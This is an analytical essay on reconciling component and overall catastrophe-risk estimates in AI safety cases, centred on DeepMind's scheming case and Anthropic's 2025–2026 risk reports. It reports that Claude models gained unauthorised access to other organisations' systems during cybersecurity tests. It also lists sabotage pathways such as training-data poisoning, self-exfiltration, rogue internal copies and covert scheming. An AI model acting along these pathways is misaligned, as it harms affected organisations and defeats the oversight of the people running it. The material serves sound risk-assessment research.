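# Reconciling component and overall risk estimates in AI safety cases

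## When do component and overall risk estimates contradict each other?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The British nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers in fields such as car making and healthcare later adopted it. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting it to frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), often with a focus on catastrophic risks.

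Where this work quantifies risk, a component estimate gives the probability of catastrophe by one particular route, and an overall estimate gives the probability of catastrophe by any route. Given the component estimates, probability theory rules out many values for the overall estimate, so a case that uses one of those values contains a mistake. But many pairs of estimates that look contradictory are answers to different questions.

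### Claims, arguments, evidence and pathways

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope where it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. In the paper's sample objective, risk is unacceptable if the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year.

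Safety engineers often shorten the scheme to claim, argument and evidence. A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 can illustrate the three parts. DeepMind's claim is that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended. The argument is that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The evidence is the model's results on proxy tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), however, lists many departures from the formal rules for such arguments, including an incomplete top-level claim and poorly defined terms.

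That structure doesn't require a probability, but *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes one in its definition. A safety case must show that the probability of catastrophe during a deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer breaks the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe into narrower claims, such as that nobody will get the model's weights off the server, and argues for each. Attaching probabilities to these claims and combining them is optional. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) favors having a separate quantitative risk model produce the probabilities, which the safety case then uses as evidence. Either approach can produce both component estimates and an overall estimate.

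A risk estimate applies to a system in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that hazards lie in a system's environment, which is why the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. Similarly, estimates of the probability of catastrophe from one AI model can differ widely between two deployments without either being wrong.

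A pathway is a route by which a system could cause or contribute to a catastrophe. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case drew up their own pathways, partly to see whether any led to severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. Some lead to harm directly, through a model's misaligned action or human error. Others, which the reviewers call precursor pathways, lead to harm indirectly, when a current model weakens the company's safety infrastructure and a successor exploits the weakness. A precursor makes the pathways that follow it more probable and more severe, so the pathways on a realistic list tend to depend on one another.

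### Two ways to reach a number

A bottom-up estimate computes the total risk from individual pathways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which multiplies how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. For cyberattacks, this means estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. A simulation then repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk.

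As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose twenty groups each try once a year to cause a disaster with a model's help, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding at every step. The probability of a disaster through this pathway is then about 2% per year.

A top-down estimate skips all this. Somebody asks an expert, or a panel, how probable a catastrophe is, and writes down the answer. The expert can take in routes that nobody has managed to describe, but nobody else can check how the answer came about. (Risk engineers also use "top-down" for fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted outcome and work back to its possible causes. A fault tree still computes its total from the parts, so the number it yields is a bottom-up one.)

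An invented case makes the possible conflicts concrete. A developer wants to deploy a model for one year, and a reviewer lists three pathways to an event that kills at least 1,000 people:

- misuse by outsiders, 2%
- loss of control over the model, 3%
- an accident through human error, 1%

The reviewer assigns each catastrophe to one pathway based on its initiating cause, so the three pathways are mutually exclusive. When the developer asks for the overall probability of catastrophe, the reviewer answers 10% in one version of the example and 1% in the other.

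The components are mutually exclusive here only because the filing rule assigns each case to one of them. Without the rule, they would probably overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure as separate pathways, but explicitly does not assume that they are mutually exclusive or independent. Clymer and colleagues mention AI systems that autonomously collaborate with bad actors to develop weapons. A filing rule must assign such a case to one component, or two people using the same list will count differently.

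### What coherence means

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues) defines a set of forecasts as coherent if and only if a single joint probability distribution over the underlying events implies all of them. This is easier to see by imagining 1,000 equally likely versions of the deployment year. The reviewer's component estimates put a misuse catastrophe in 20 versions, a loss-of-control catastrophe in 30 and an accident in 10, with no overlap, so 60 versions include one of the three.

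If the overall probability is 1%, only 10 of the 1,000 years contain a catastrophe of any kind, which contradicts the estimate that 30 contain one from loss of control. An overall probability of 10% is consistent with the estimates on the list. In that case 100 years contain a catastrophe, 60 of them from listed causes and the other 40 from causes not on the list.

The same asymmetry appears when we measure incoherence in money. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The measure was built for AI forecasters, but it works for anyone's probabilities. Suppose the reviewer will buy or sell, at the stated odds, tickets that pay $100 if an event occurs.

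With the overall judgment at 1%, a trader buys the ticket on "any catastrophe" for $1 and sells the reviewer the three pathway tickets for $2, $3 and $1, which leaves the trader $5 ahead. If a listed catastrophe happens, the trader collects $100 on the "any catastrophe" ticket and pays $100 on a pathway ticket. If none happens, the trader keeps the $5. Even if the pathways could overlap, selling only the loss-of-control ticket for $3 would guarantee the trader $2.

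If the overall judgment is 10%, the trader instead sells the "any catastrophe" ticket for $10, buys the three pathway tickets for $6 and keeps $4. This profit is safe only if the list of pathways is complete. If a catastrophe happens through an unlisted pathway, the trader owes $100, none of the pathway tickets pays out, and the trader loses $96 overall.

The gap in percentage points doesn't measure the size of a contradiction very well. If one forecaster gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%, both pairs miss the required sum of 100% by ten points. But under the formula that Paleka and colleagues derive, the first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057, because the formula weighs errors near 0 and 100% more heavily. That weighting seems right for catastrophe estimates, where the difference between 1% and 3% is a factor of three.

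### The limits on a total

If a list covers every route to catastrophe, the overall probability $P$ has to be at least as large as the largest component and no larger than the sum of them all:

$$\max(p_1, \dots, p_n) \le P \le \min(1,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n)$$

Every loss-of-control catastrophe is a catastrophe, so the probability of any catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of a loss-of-control catastrophe. It is also no higher than the sum of the pathway probabilities, because the sum counts a year more than once if several pathways cause a catastrophe in it. These bounds go back to George Boole in the nineteenth century and hold regardless of how the pathways depend on one another.

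Where the total falls between the largest component and the sum of the components depends on how the pathways overlap. If the pathways exclude one another, the total equals the sum. If they are independent, so that one occurring doesn't change the probability of the others, the total is $1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$. If they overlap fully, so that the smaller ones occur only in years when the largest does, the total equals the largest component.

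| Relation between the components | 2%, 3% and 1% | 20%, 30% and 10% | 1,000 components at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 6% | 60% | 100% |
| Independent | 5.9% | 49.6% | 63.2% |
| Fully overlapping | 3% | 30% | 0.1% |

For a handful of rare pathways, the total risk is nearly the same whether they are mutually exclusive or independent, and even full overlap only halves it in the reviewer's case. With many components, the bounds on the total become nearly useless. The last column roughly matches the situation of a developer running a thousand copies of a model, each with a small chance of causing a disaster.

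Clymer and colleagues discuss that situation and call the independence formula naive. One of their reasons is that developers react to failed attempts. Suppose a company withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one of them attempting something catastrophic. Then the question is whether an attempt succeeds before any attempt gets caught. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 0.9% chance of being caught, success comes first in one case out of ten, and a thousand attempts carry a risk of about 10%, compared with 63% under the naive formula. (Even this is too simple, as Clymer and colleagues note, because a system whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn something about the controls.)

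Dependence has the opposite effect within a single pathway. All the steps have to succeed, so the pathway can't be more probable than its least probable step, and correlation between the steps raises its probability. Two steps at 50% each give 25% if they are independent but anything up to 50% if they tend to succeed together. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the correlations is laborious, since even ten parameters form forty-five pairs.

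For the reviewer's three pathways, the admissible overall judgments depend on two facts about the list.

| | The list is complete | The list may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways exclude one another | exactly 6% | 6% or more |
| Pathways may overlap | 3% to 6% | 3% or more |

An overall estimate of 10% is consistent only with the right-hand column. An estimate of 1% doesn't fit any column, because adding pathways can only raise the total. An estimate of 4% would contradict the component estimates under the reviewer's filing rule, but not if the pathways are allowed to overlap.

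### Conditions and time horizons

Experts often find it easier to estimate risk under a condition. The law of total probability then fixes the overall figure. If $C$ is catastrophe and $M$ is the model's being misaligned,

$$P(C) = P(C \mid M)\,P(M) + P(C \mid \text{not } M)\,(1 - P(M))$$

Suppose an expert gives the model a 20% chance of being misaligned, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 12% if it is and 0.5% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 2.4% plus 0.4%, or 2.8%, and any other figure contradicts the component estimates. If the expert doesn't give the 20%, the overall figure must still lie between 0.5% and 12%. Checking this also guards against the common mistake of comparing the 12%, which assumes misalignment, with another person's unconditional estimate.

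Risk estimates contradict each other if they give a catastrophe before 2030 a higher probability than a catastrophe before 2040, because any catastrophe before 2030 is also one before 2040. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies the same idea to forecasts of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, a number that cannot go down. The rule applies only to estimates of cumulative risk held at the same time. The risk in each single year may well fall as safeguards improve, and a person may lower an estimate after learning something new.

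### Expected harm adds up, and probability often doesn't

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. One advantage over using probability alone is that the pathways' expected harms add up to the overall expected harm, however the pathways depend on one another.

Suppose two kinds of cyberattack each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and each would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion for each and $2 billion together, however the attacks are correlated. A 10% chance of losing $20 billion, if they always happen in the same year, and a 20% chance of losing $10 billion, if they never do, both come to $2 billion. The result is the same if the attacks are independent. But the probability of at least one attack does depend on the correlation. It is 10% if they always coincide, 19% if they are independent,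 and 20% if they never coincide.

Adding expected harms works only if each loss is counted once. If both attacks would destroy the same power grid, the second has little left to damage, so the analyst has to assign each dollar of loss to one attack or the other before adding. After that, overlap can't explain a mismatch between component and total expected harm, and any mismatch means there is an error or something is missing.

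But switching to expected harm doesn't solve the problem for a safety case. The thresholds that Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues propose are probabilities, meant to limit how likely a severe outcome is, and expected harm doesn't measure that. In the cyber example, the expected damage is always $2 billion, while the probability of losing more than $15 billion in a year is 10%, 1% or zero, depending on how the attacks are related.

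### Contradictions that are only apparent

Component and overall risk estimates are incoherent only if they come from the same person and concern the same kind of event, caused by the same system over the same period. AI risk work often leaves at least one of these unspecified.

Most obviously, the two estimates may use different severity thresholds. California's law SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Buhl and colleagues use 1,000 deaths in their sample objective, but elsewhere in the paper describe catastrophic harm in terms of tens of thousands of lives. DeepMind's case uses the term "severe harm" without defining it. Its external reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. So a 3% component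 estimate and a 1% overall estimate may be compatible if the component estimate covers events with more than 50 deaths and the overall estimate covers only those with more than 10,000.

Unclear system boundaries cause similar problems. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also found that the risk categories in DeepMind's safety framework (misuse, machine-learning research and development, and misalignment) leave out honest mistakes and combinations such as misuse of a misaligned model. An estimate for all severe harm would include these risks, so it would cover more than the sum of the estimates for the three categories.

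Time periods are just as easy to confuse, because some authors state risk per year and others per deployment. At a constant 6% per year, cumulative risk reaches 10% after about twenty months. If the reviewer's three figures were annual and the overall estimate of 10% covered a twenty-month deployment, the estimates would not contradict each other.

Confidence in a claim about risk is also easy to mistake for a risk estimate. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk of misuse is below 2% has not assigned a 10% probability to a catastrophe, because if the claim is false, the risk might be 2.1%. Murray and colleagues mention several proposals that assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them into a confidence in its conclusion. That figure describes how strong the argument is, so it can't be added to the pathway probabilities.

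An overall estimate may also include risk from pathways that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues model a selection of representative scenarios because there are too many possible scenarios to cover. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk. We should then expect a top-down estimate to exceed the sum of the component estimates. For example, the reviewer's 10% could mean 6% from listed pathways and 4% from all others.

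This defence can explain any excess if nobody has to state the residual. To test it, one can ask the reviewer how probable a catastrophe is by a route that isn't on the list. If the reviewer says 4%, the estimates are coherent, though it is fair to ask why two fifths of the risk should come from routes the reviewer can't name. If the reviewer says 0.5%, the total should be 6.5%, so the original estimates contradict each other.

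A group's median component estimates can contradict its median overall estimate even when everyone uses the same definitions and makes no mistakes. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of two mutually exclusive causes of catastrophe that together cover every possibility.

| | Cause A | Cause B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
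| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% |

Each expert's estimates are coherent, but the median estimates for the two causes sum to 2%, while the median total is 10%. Two of the three experts see a large danger but disagree about which cause it comes from, so the median for each cause discards the one large estimate. The medians for the causes can also sum to more than the median total. If the experts answer (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) percent, those medians sum to 8% and the median total is 4%.

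Means don't have this problem. Predd and colleagues show that averaging the estimates of coherent judges who have all assessed the same events gives a coherent result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that, for exclusive events, averaging the experts' estimates and then adding gives the same answer as adding first. Logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, lacks that property. Plain geometric means, a similar method, give about 2.1% for each cause in the table and 5.8% for the total. However, one extreme answer can dominate a mean, which is a good reason to prefer medians for a single question but not to add those medians together.

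Similarly, *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* observes that the 95% quantile of total demand across several sites (the level that total demand has a 95% chance of staying under) is almost always smaller than the sum of the 95% quantiles for the individual sites, and calls it nonsensical to require them to match. A developer who added up cautious upper bounds for each pathway's annual damage would usually overstate the corresponding bound for the total.

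The people forecasting also change between questions. In *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, a discussion of AI forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, commenters suggested that different people may have answered the related questions and that some forecasters may have forgotten to update old answers. They also pointed out that medians don't add.

If every expert's estimate of overall risk is at least as large as their own estimate for loss of control, then the median overall estimate is at least as large as the median for loss of control. So if a panel's median is 3% for loss of control and 1% for overall risk, and the same people answered both questions about the same event, at least one of them incoherently gave a lower estimate for overall risk than for loss of control.

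## How do published AI risk reports get from pathways to an overall rating?

Since October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published reports that examine individual pathways to catastrophe and end with an overall rating. The ratings are words such as "very low" and "low", so coherence tests that need numbers only partly apply to them. Anthropic nevertheless writes in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, that these reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models.

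The series began with a pilot on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own inside an organisation that relies on it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe is very low, but not fully negligible. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) starts with general evidence about the model Claude Opus 4, including capability tests and alignment audits. It argues that this evidence gives strong reassurance against pathways that the model would have to carry out reliably over a long time without being detected, and less reassurance against other pathways. The same evidence therefore lowers the estimates for many pathways, and if that evidence is misleading, all of those estimates are too low.

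In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic as explaining the rating to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. This explanation replaces one undefined expression with another, and a reader could take it to mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million.

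### Eight pathways and one rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* extends the method to four broad dangers, which the company calls threat models, and rates each of them.

| Threat model | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
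| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report lists eight sabotage pathways. For each, Anthropic describes how many misaligned actions it would take and how complex they would be, then grades the reasons for thinking the pathway unlikely. One reason is the model's lack of propensity, meaning it seems disinclined to act this way.

| Pathway | Actions required | Lack of propensity as a reason for reassurance |
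|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Many, simple | Strong |
| Undermining a few important safety experiments | Few, complex | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Few, complex | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate in number and complexity | Strong |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating alone | Few, complex | Moderate |
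| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderate number, complex | Moderate |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong |

These grades measure the strength of an argument. Anthropic's summary of the eight pathways doesn't give any of them a risk rating, so there are no ratings to add up. The overall rating still limits the risk of each pathway, because total risk can't be lower than the risk from any single pathway. Since Anthropic rates sabotage risk "very low", it must hold that the risk from unauthorised copies inside the company is no higher than "very low". The table lists one moderate and one weak reason for reassurance about that pathway. Anthropic would add that the pathway requires complex actions, and that its general findings about the model provide more reassurance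 when a pathway is hard to carry out.

Anthropic's inference from the eight pathways to overall risk depends on its claim that the pathways are "sufficiently representative". It defines this to mean that a strong case against each pathway would provide reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk overall. It expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to come through these pathways or similar ones that the same mitigating factors address.

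This treats the list as a sample. A sample can show that a typical pathway is improbable, but the total risk also depends on how many pathways there are. If each of the eight had a probability of 0.01%, they would add up to 0.08%, and a hundred similar but unlisted pathways would add another 1%. These figures are invented, as Anthropic gives none. The argument is stronger if a single cause, such as the model being well aligned, makes all the pathways less likely, because the number of pathways then matters much less.

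Anthropic also explains that none of the pathways directly causes mass casualties, and that it looks at intermediate outcomes that make a later catastrophe more likely. Its example of a very large effect is a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. If that likelihood would otherwise be 10%, successful sabotage that increased it by half would raise it to 15%, and a 1% chance of such sabotage would add 0.05 percentage points. Either the 1% or the 0.05 points could defensibly be called the size of the sabotage risk, and readers can't tell from a verbal rating which one it describes.

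Anthropic also applies the sabotage rating to the risk that its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and to the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. With ten such developers, the industry-wide risk could be almost ten times the risk that Anthropic adds, so both can be "very low" only if the term covers a wide range.

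### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

The next report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), covers a single, more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It rates the risk from the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It keeps the first six pathways from the February table and drops the two outside Anthropic, because only a small group of customers had access to the model.

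Anthropic also changed which mistakes count as sabotage. Its February definition included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations, but its April definition excludes "honest mistakes". The two ratings therefore cover different events, and comparing them understates any rise in risk if the excluded events became more likely. Even setting this change aside, the April wording implies that risk can rise without leaving the "very low" range.

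The April report derives its rating from two assessments, which Anthropic calls pillars. The first covers the risk that the model attempts a harmful action, and the second covers the risk that an attempt succeeds despite safeguards. If these risks were quantified, the probability of harm would be the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability of success given an attempt.

The condition "given an attempt" matters because the two pillars share evidence. Anthropic describes its sources as "often independent", but tests of the model's covert capabilities (its ability to act without revealing what it is doing) feed into both pillars. Suppose there is a 10% chance that these tests badly understate the model's abilities:

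| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are right (90%) | 1% | 2% |
| Tests are wrong (10%) | 10% | 50% |
| Weighted average | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the two averages gives a risk of about 0.13%. The true figure in this invented example is about 0.52%, four times as high, because an attempt is a sign that the tests were wrong. Given an attempt, the chance of success is about 27% rather than 6.8%.

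A low rating may rest partly on evidence from outside the pathway analysis. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a post that current alignment assessments aren't critical, because a catastrophe caused by models at the level of Mythos Preview already seems unlikely before anyone looks at the assessments. If that is right, the overall rating is mostly a top-down judgment, and finding a flaw in one pathway's argument might not change it much.

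### The August decomposition

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, which runs to 186 pages, puts the eight pathways inside an explicit formula. Its section on misalignment covers the models Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a more capable model for internal use. The quantity in question is the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

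$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first part is harm through the eight listed pathways, and the second is harm through any other pathway. Both cover only misalignment that arises naturally in training. The third part is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately puts into a model. Because $R$ is an expected harm, it is the sum of the three parts.

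Anthropic then splits the listed part by type of misalignment:

$$R_{\text{listed}} = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}}$$

Misalignment is known if there is reason to think that it exists in a given form and magnitude. The other two terms cover unknown misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears under conditions so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss it. Each of the three terms is a product:

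$$R_i = P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that this type of misalignment occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Numbered claims give verbal values for the factors.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
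| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports many of the other claims, because finding no misalignment is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Claim 1 isn't itself a factor in the formula.

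The table shows how "low" claims can produce a "very low" conclusion. If the expected harm from known misalignment is low before mitigation, and mitigation would probably prevent most of it, the remaining expected harm could reasonably count as very low. For pervasive misalignment, the conclusion must depend mainly on its probability, because Anthropic expresses only modest confidence in mitigation.

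In his newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts both equations and the product as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. He also disputes Claim 6, arguing that if a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic's detection methods would already have failed, so its safeguards would probably fail too. The point about attempts and success applies here as well, because $U$ has to describe mitigation in the cases where the misalignment exists, and those are the cases where Anthropic is most mistaken about the model.

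### Where the August ratings do not fit

In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic finds the risk through the listed pathways very low but assigns a rating of "low" out of caution, because uncertainty has increased. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

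Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases before the August report.

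If these incidents show that serious misalignment is more likely, or safeguards less effective, than Anthropic had assumed, some factor in the formula should rise. If they suggest that the eight pathways miss something, the term for unlisted pathways should rise. Anthropic could also keep every claim and add a separate allowance for the argument being wrong. Any of these changes would make the parts consistent with the total. If Anthropic raises only the total, readers can't tell which part of the assessment it now trusts less.

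A second difficulty is that Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, one of the three parts of the total, as "low". As Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating therefore can't be below "low", whatever the other claims establish. An overall rating of "very low" would have been inconsistent with Claim 8 even without the cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's remark about "very low" is compatible with Claim 8 if it concerns only the listed pathways, in which case "low" is the right rating for the total, but it contradicts Claim 8 if it concerns misalignment risk as a whole. Alternatively, the heading of Claim 8 may use "low" loosely, to mean small enough to set aside. That would fit Mowshowitz's description of the claim as a reason for confining the analysis to naturally arising misalignment. But by the report's own ratings, the risk set aside is larger than the one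 analyzed. In Anthropic's August report, Claims 1 to 6 take up about 36 pages, and Claim 8 takes up less than one.

Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is a judgment about the list of pathways and doesn't give the size of the risk from unlisted ones. Mowshowitz objects that a list of eight dangers supports conclusions about other dangers only if the company didn't prepare for those eight in particular. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam questions in advance may get full marks without knowing much about the rest of the subject.

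The August report also assesses the pathways one by one, in a short section after the claims. This is a useful check in principle, because adding up the risk from each pathway should give the same total as adding up the risk from each type of misalignment. But Mowshowitz finds that the pathway assessments mostly follow from the earlier arguments, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

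### Can verbal ratings be added?

When a scale only ranks risks, the one rule for adding them is that the total rating is at least as high as the highest rating among the parts, since no part can be negative. The objection based on Claim 8 needs only this rule, so it works wherever the boundary between "very low" and "low" lies, provided both terms refer to the same scale.

Calculating an upper limit requires numbers. Mowshowitz notes that the ratings have no strict definitions, so the boundaries used here are invented. "Very low" means a probability below 0.1%, "low" means 0.1% to 1%, and "medium" means 1% to 10%. If we ignore overlap between the parts, the possible totals are as follows.

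| Parts | Range of the total | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Three rated "very low" | 0% to 0.3% | Very low or low |
| Eight rated "very low" | 0% to 0.8% | Very low or low |
| One "low" and two "very low" | 0.1% to 1.2% | Low or medium |
| Eight rated "low" | 0.8% to 8% | Low or medium |

When each category spans a factor of ten, the highest-rated part often makes up most of the total, so giving the total the same rating is a reasonable shortcut for two or three parts but unreliable for eight. In the last row, the total would be "medium" for most combinations of figures within the "low" range. The same problem applies to the four threat models in the February report. Anthropic writes in the executive summary that risks are low for each of them, but the combined risk may or may not be low.

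Multiplying ratings is harder still, because the August formula combines a probability, an amount of harm and a fraction, and "low" means something different for each. A low probability of extinction can mean more expected harm than a high probability of a minor accident. To multiply the ratings, Anthropic would need to define a unit of harm as well as numerical ranges, and the February report does not set even a threshold for catastrophe. It uses the term "in its plain meaning" and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

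Undefined words also obscure disagreements. Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the minimum defensible rating for misalignment risk and leans towards "medium", though he agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. He may think the probability is several times higher than Anthropic does, or they may have similar estimates and label them differently.

### A rating that Anthropic later changed

The August report also revised one of the February ratings, for a risk from chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a cybersecurity perspective, identifies it as the risk from non-novel weapons. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February and now judged that it had been "low". Mowshowitz cites the part of the report on chemical and biological weapons but mentions the revision while discussing misalignment, so a reader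 could easily think Anthropic had re-rated sabotage.

The reason, according to the same commentary, was that the classifiers meant to block help with such weapons had a gap in coverage that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. The Next Web reports that 133 million conversations with contractors took place without the classifiers. The February rating therefore relied on a safeguard that was missing from part of the company's own activity.

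This correction affects how much weight a "very low" rating from the same process deserves, though it isn't direct evidence about misalignment, where the threat and most of the evidence are different. Anthropic gave four ratings in February, and within six months it found that one had missed a relevant exposure and was too low. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it shows that unlisted risks can be large enough to change a rating. Mowshowitz similarly takes the revision as a sign of potential further errors.

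### What METR's reviews add

METR's reviews distinguish whether a rating is right from whether the report justifies it. For the February report, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concentrates on the justification. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The risk could still be very low, since METR's conclusion is about the strength of the argument, not the size of the risk.

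METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the August report and draws on a private version of it and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

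These two findings are consistent because Anthropic treats the doubling as a warning that comes well before the danger it worries about most, an acceleration by a factor of at least a thousand within a year. A model can therefore cross the threshold while the probability of catastrophe remains low. The finding would be a problem for a rating that relied on the threshold being far away.

METR had much less information when it reviewed the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but they have to take most of the underlying evidence on trust. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact passages,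 though METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their safety frameworks around separate categories of dangerous capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels within each domain. Reaching a threshold calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe, so the results for separate categories can't be combined into a total. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is closer to a risk assessment, but it isn't an overall estimate because it leaves out misuse.

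METR has assessed one pathway, rogue deployment, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary of that work. METR concluded that AI agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It explicitly excluded indirect ways of undermining human control, such as several of the research sabotage pathways on Anthropic's list. The result therefore covers only one component of risk at these companies, and an overall estimate would have to include the excluded pathways.

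### A low rating and a high estimate of extinction risk

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He also judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger had been one of the pilot report's two internal reviewers, as Bowman and colleagues note, so he knew well what the company's ratings covered.

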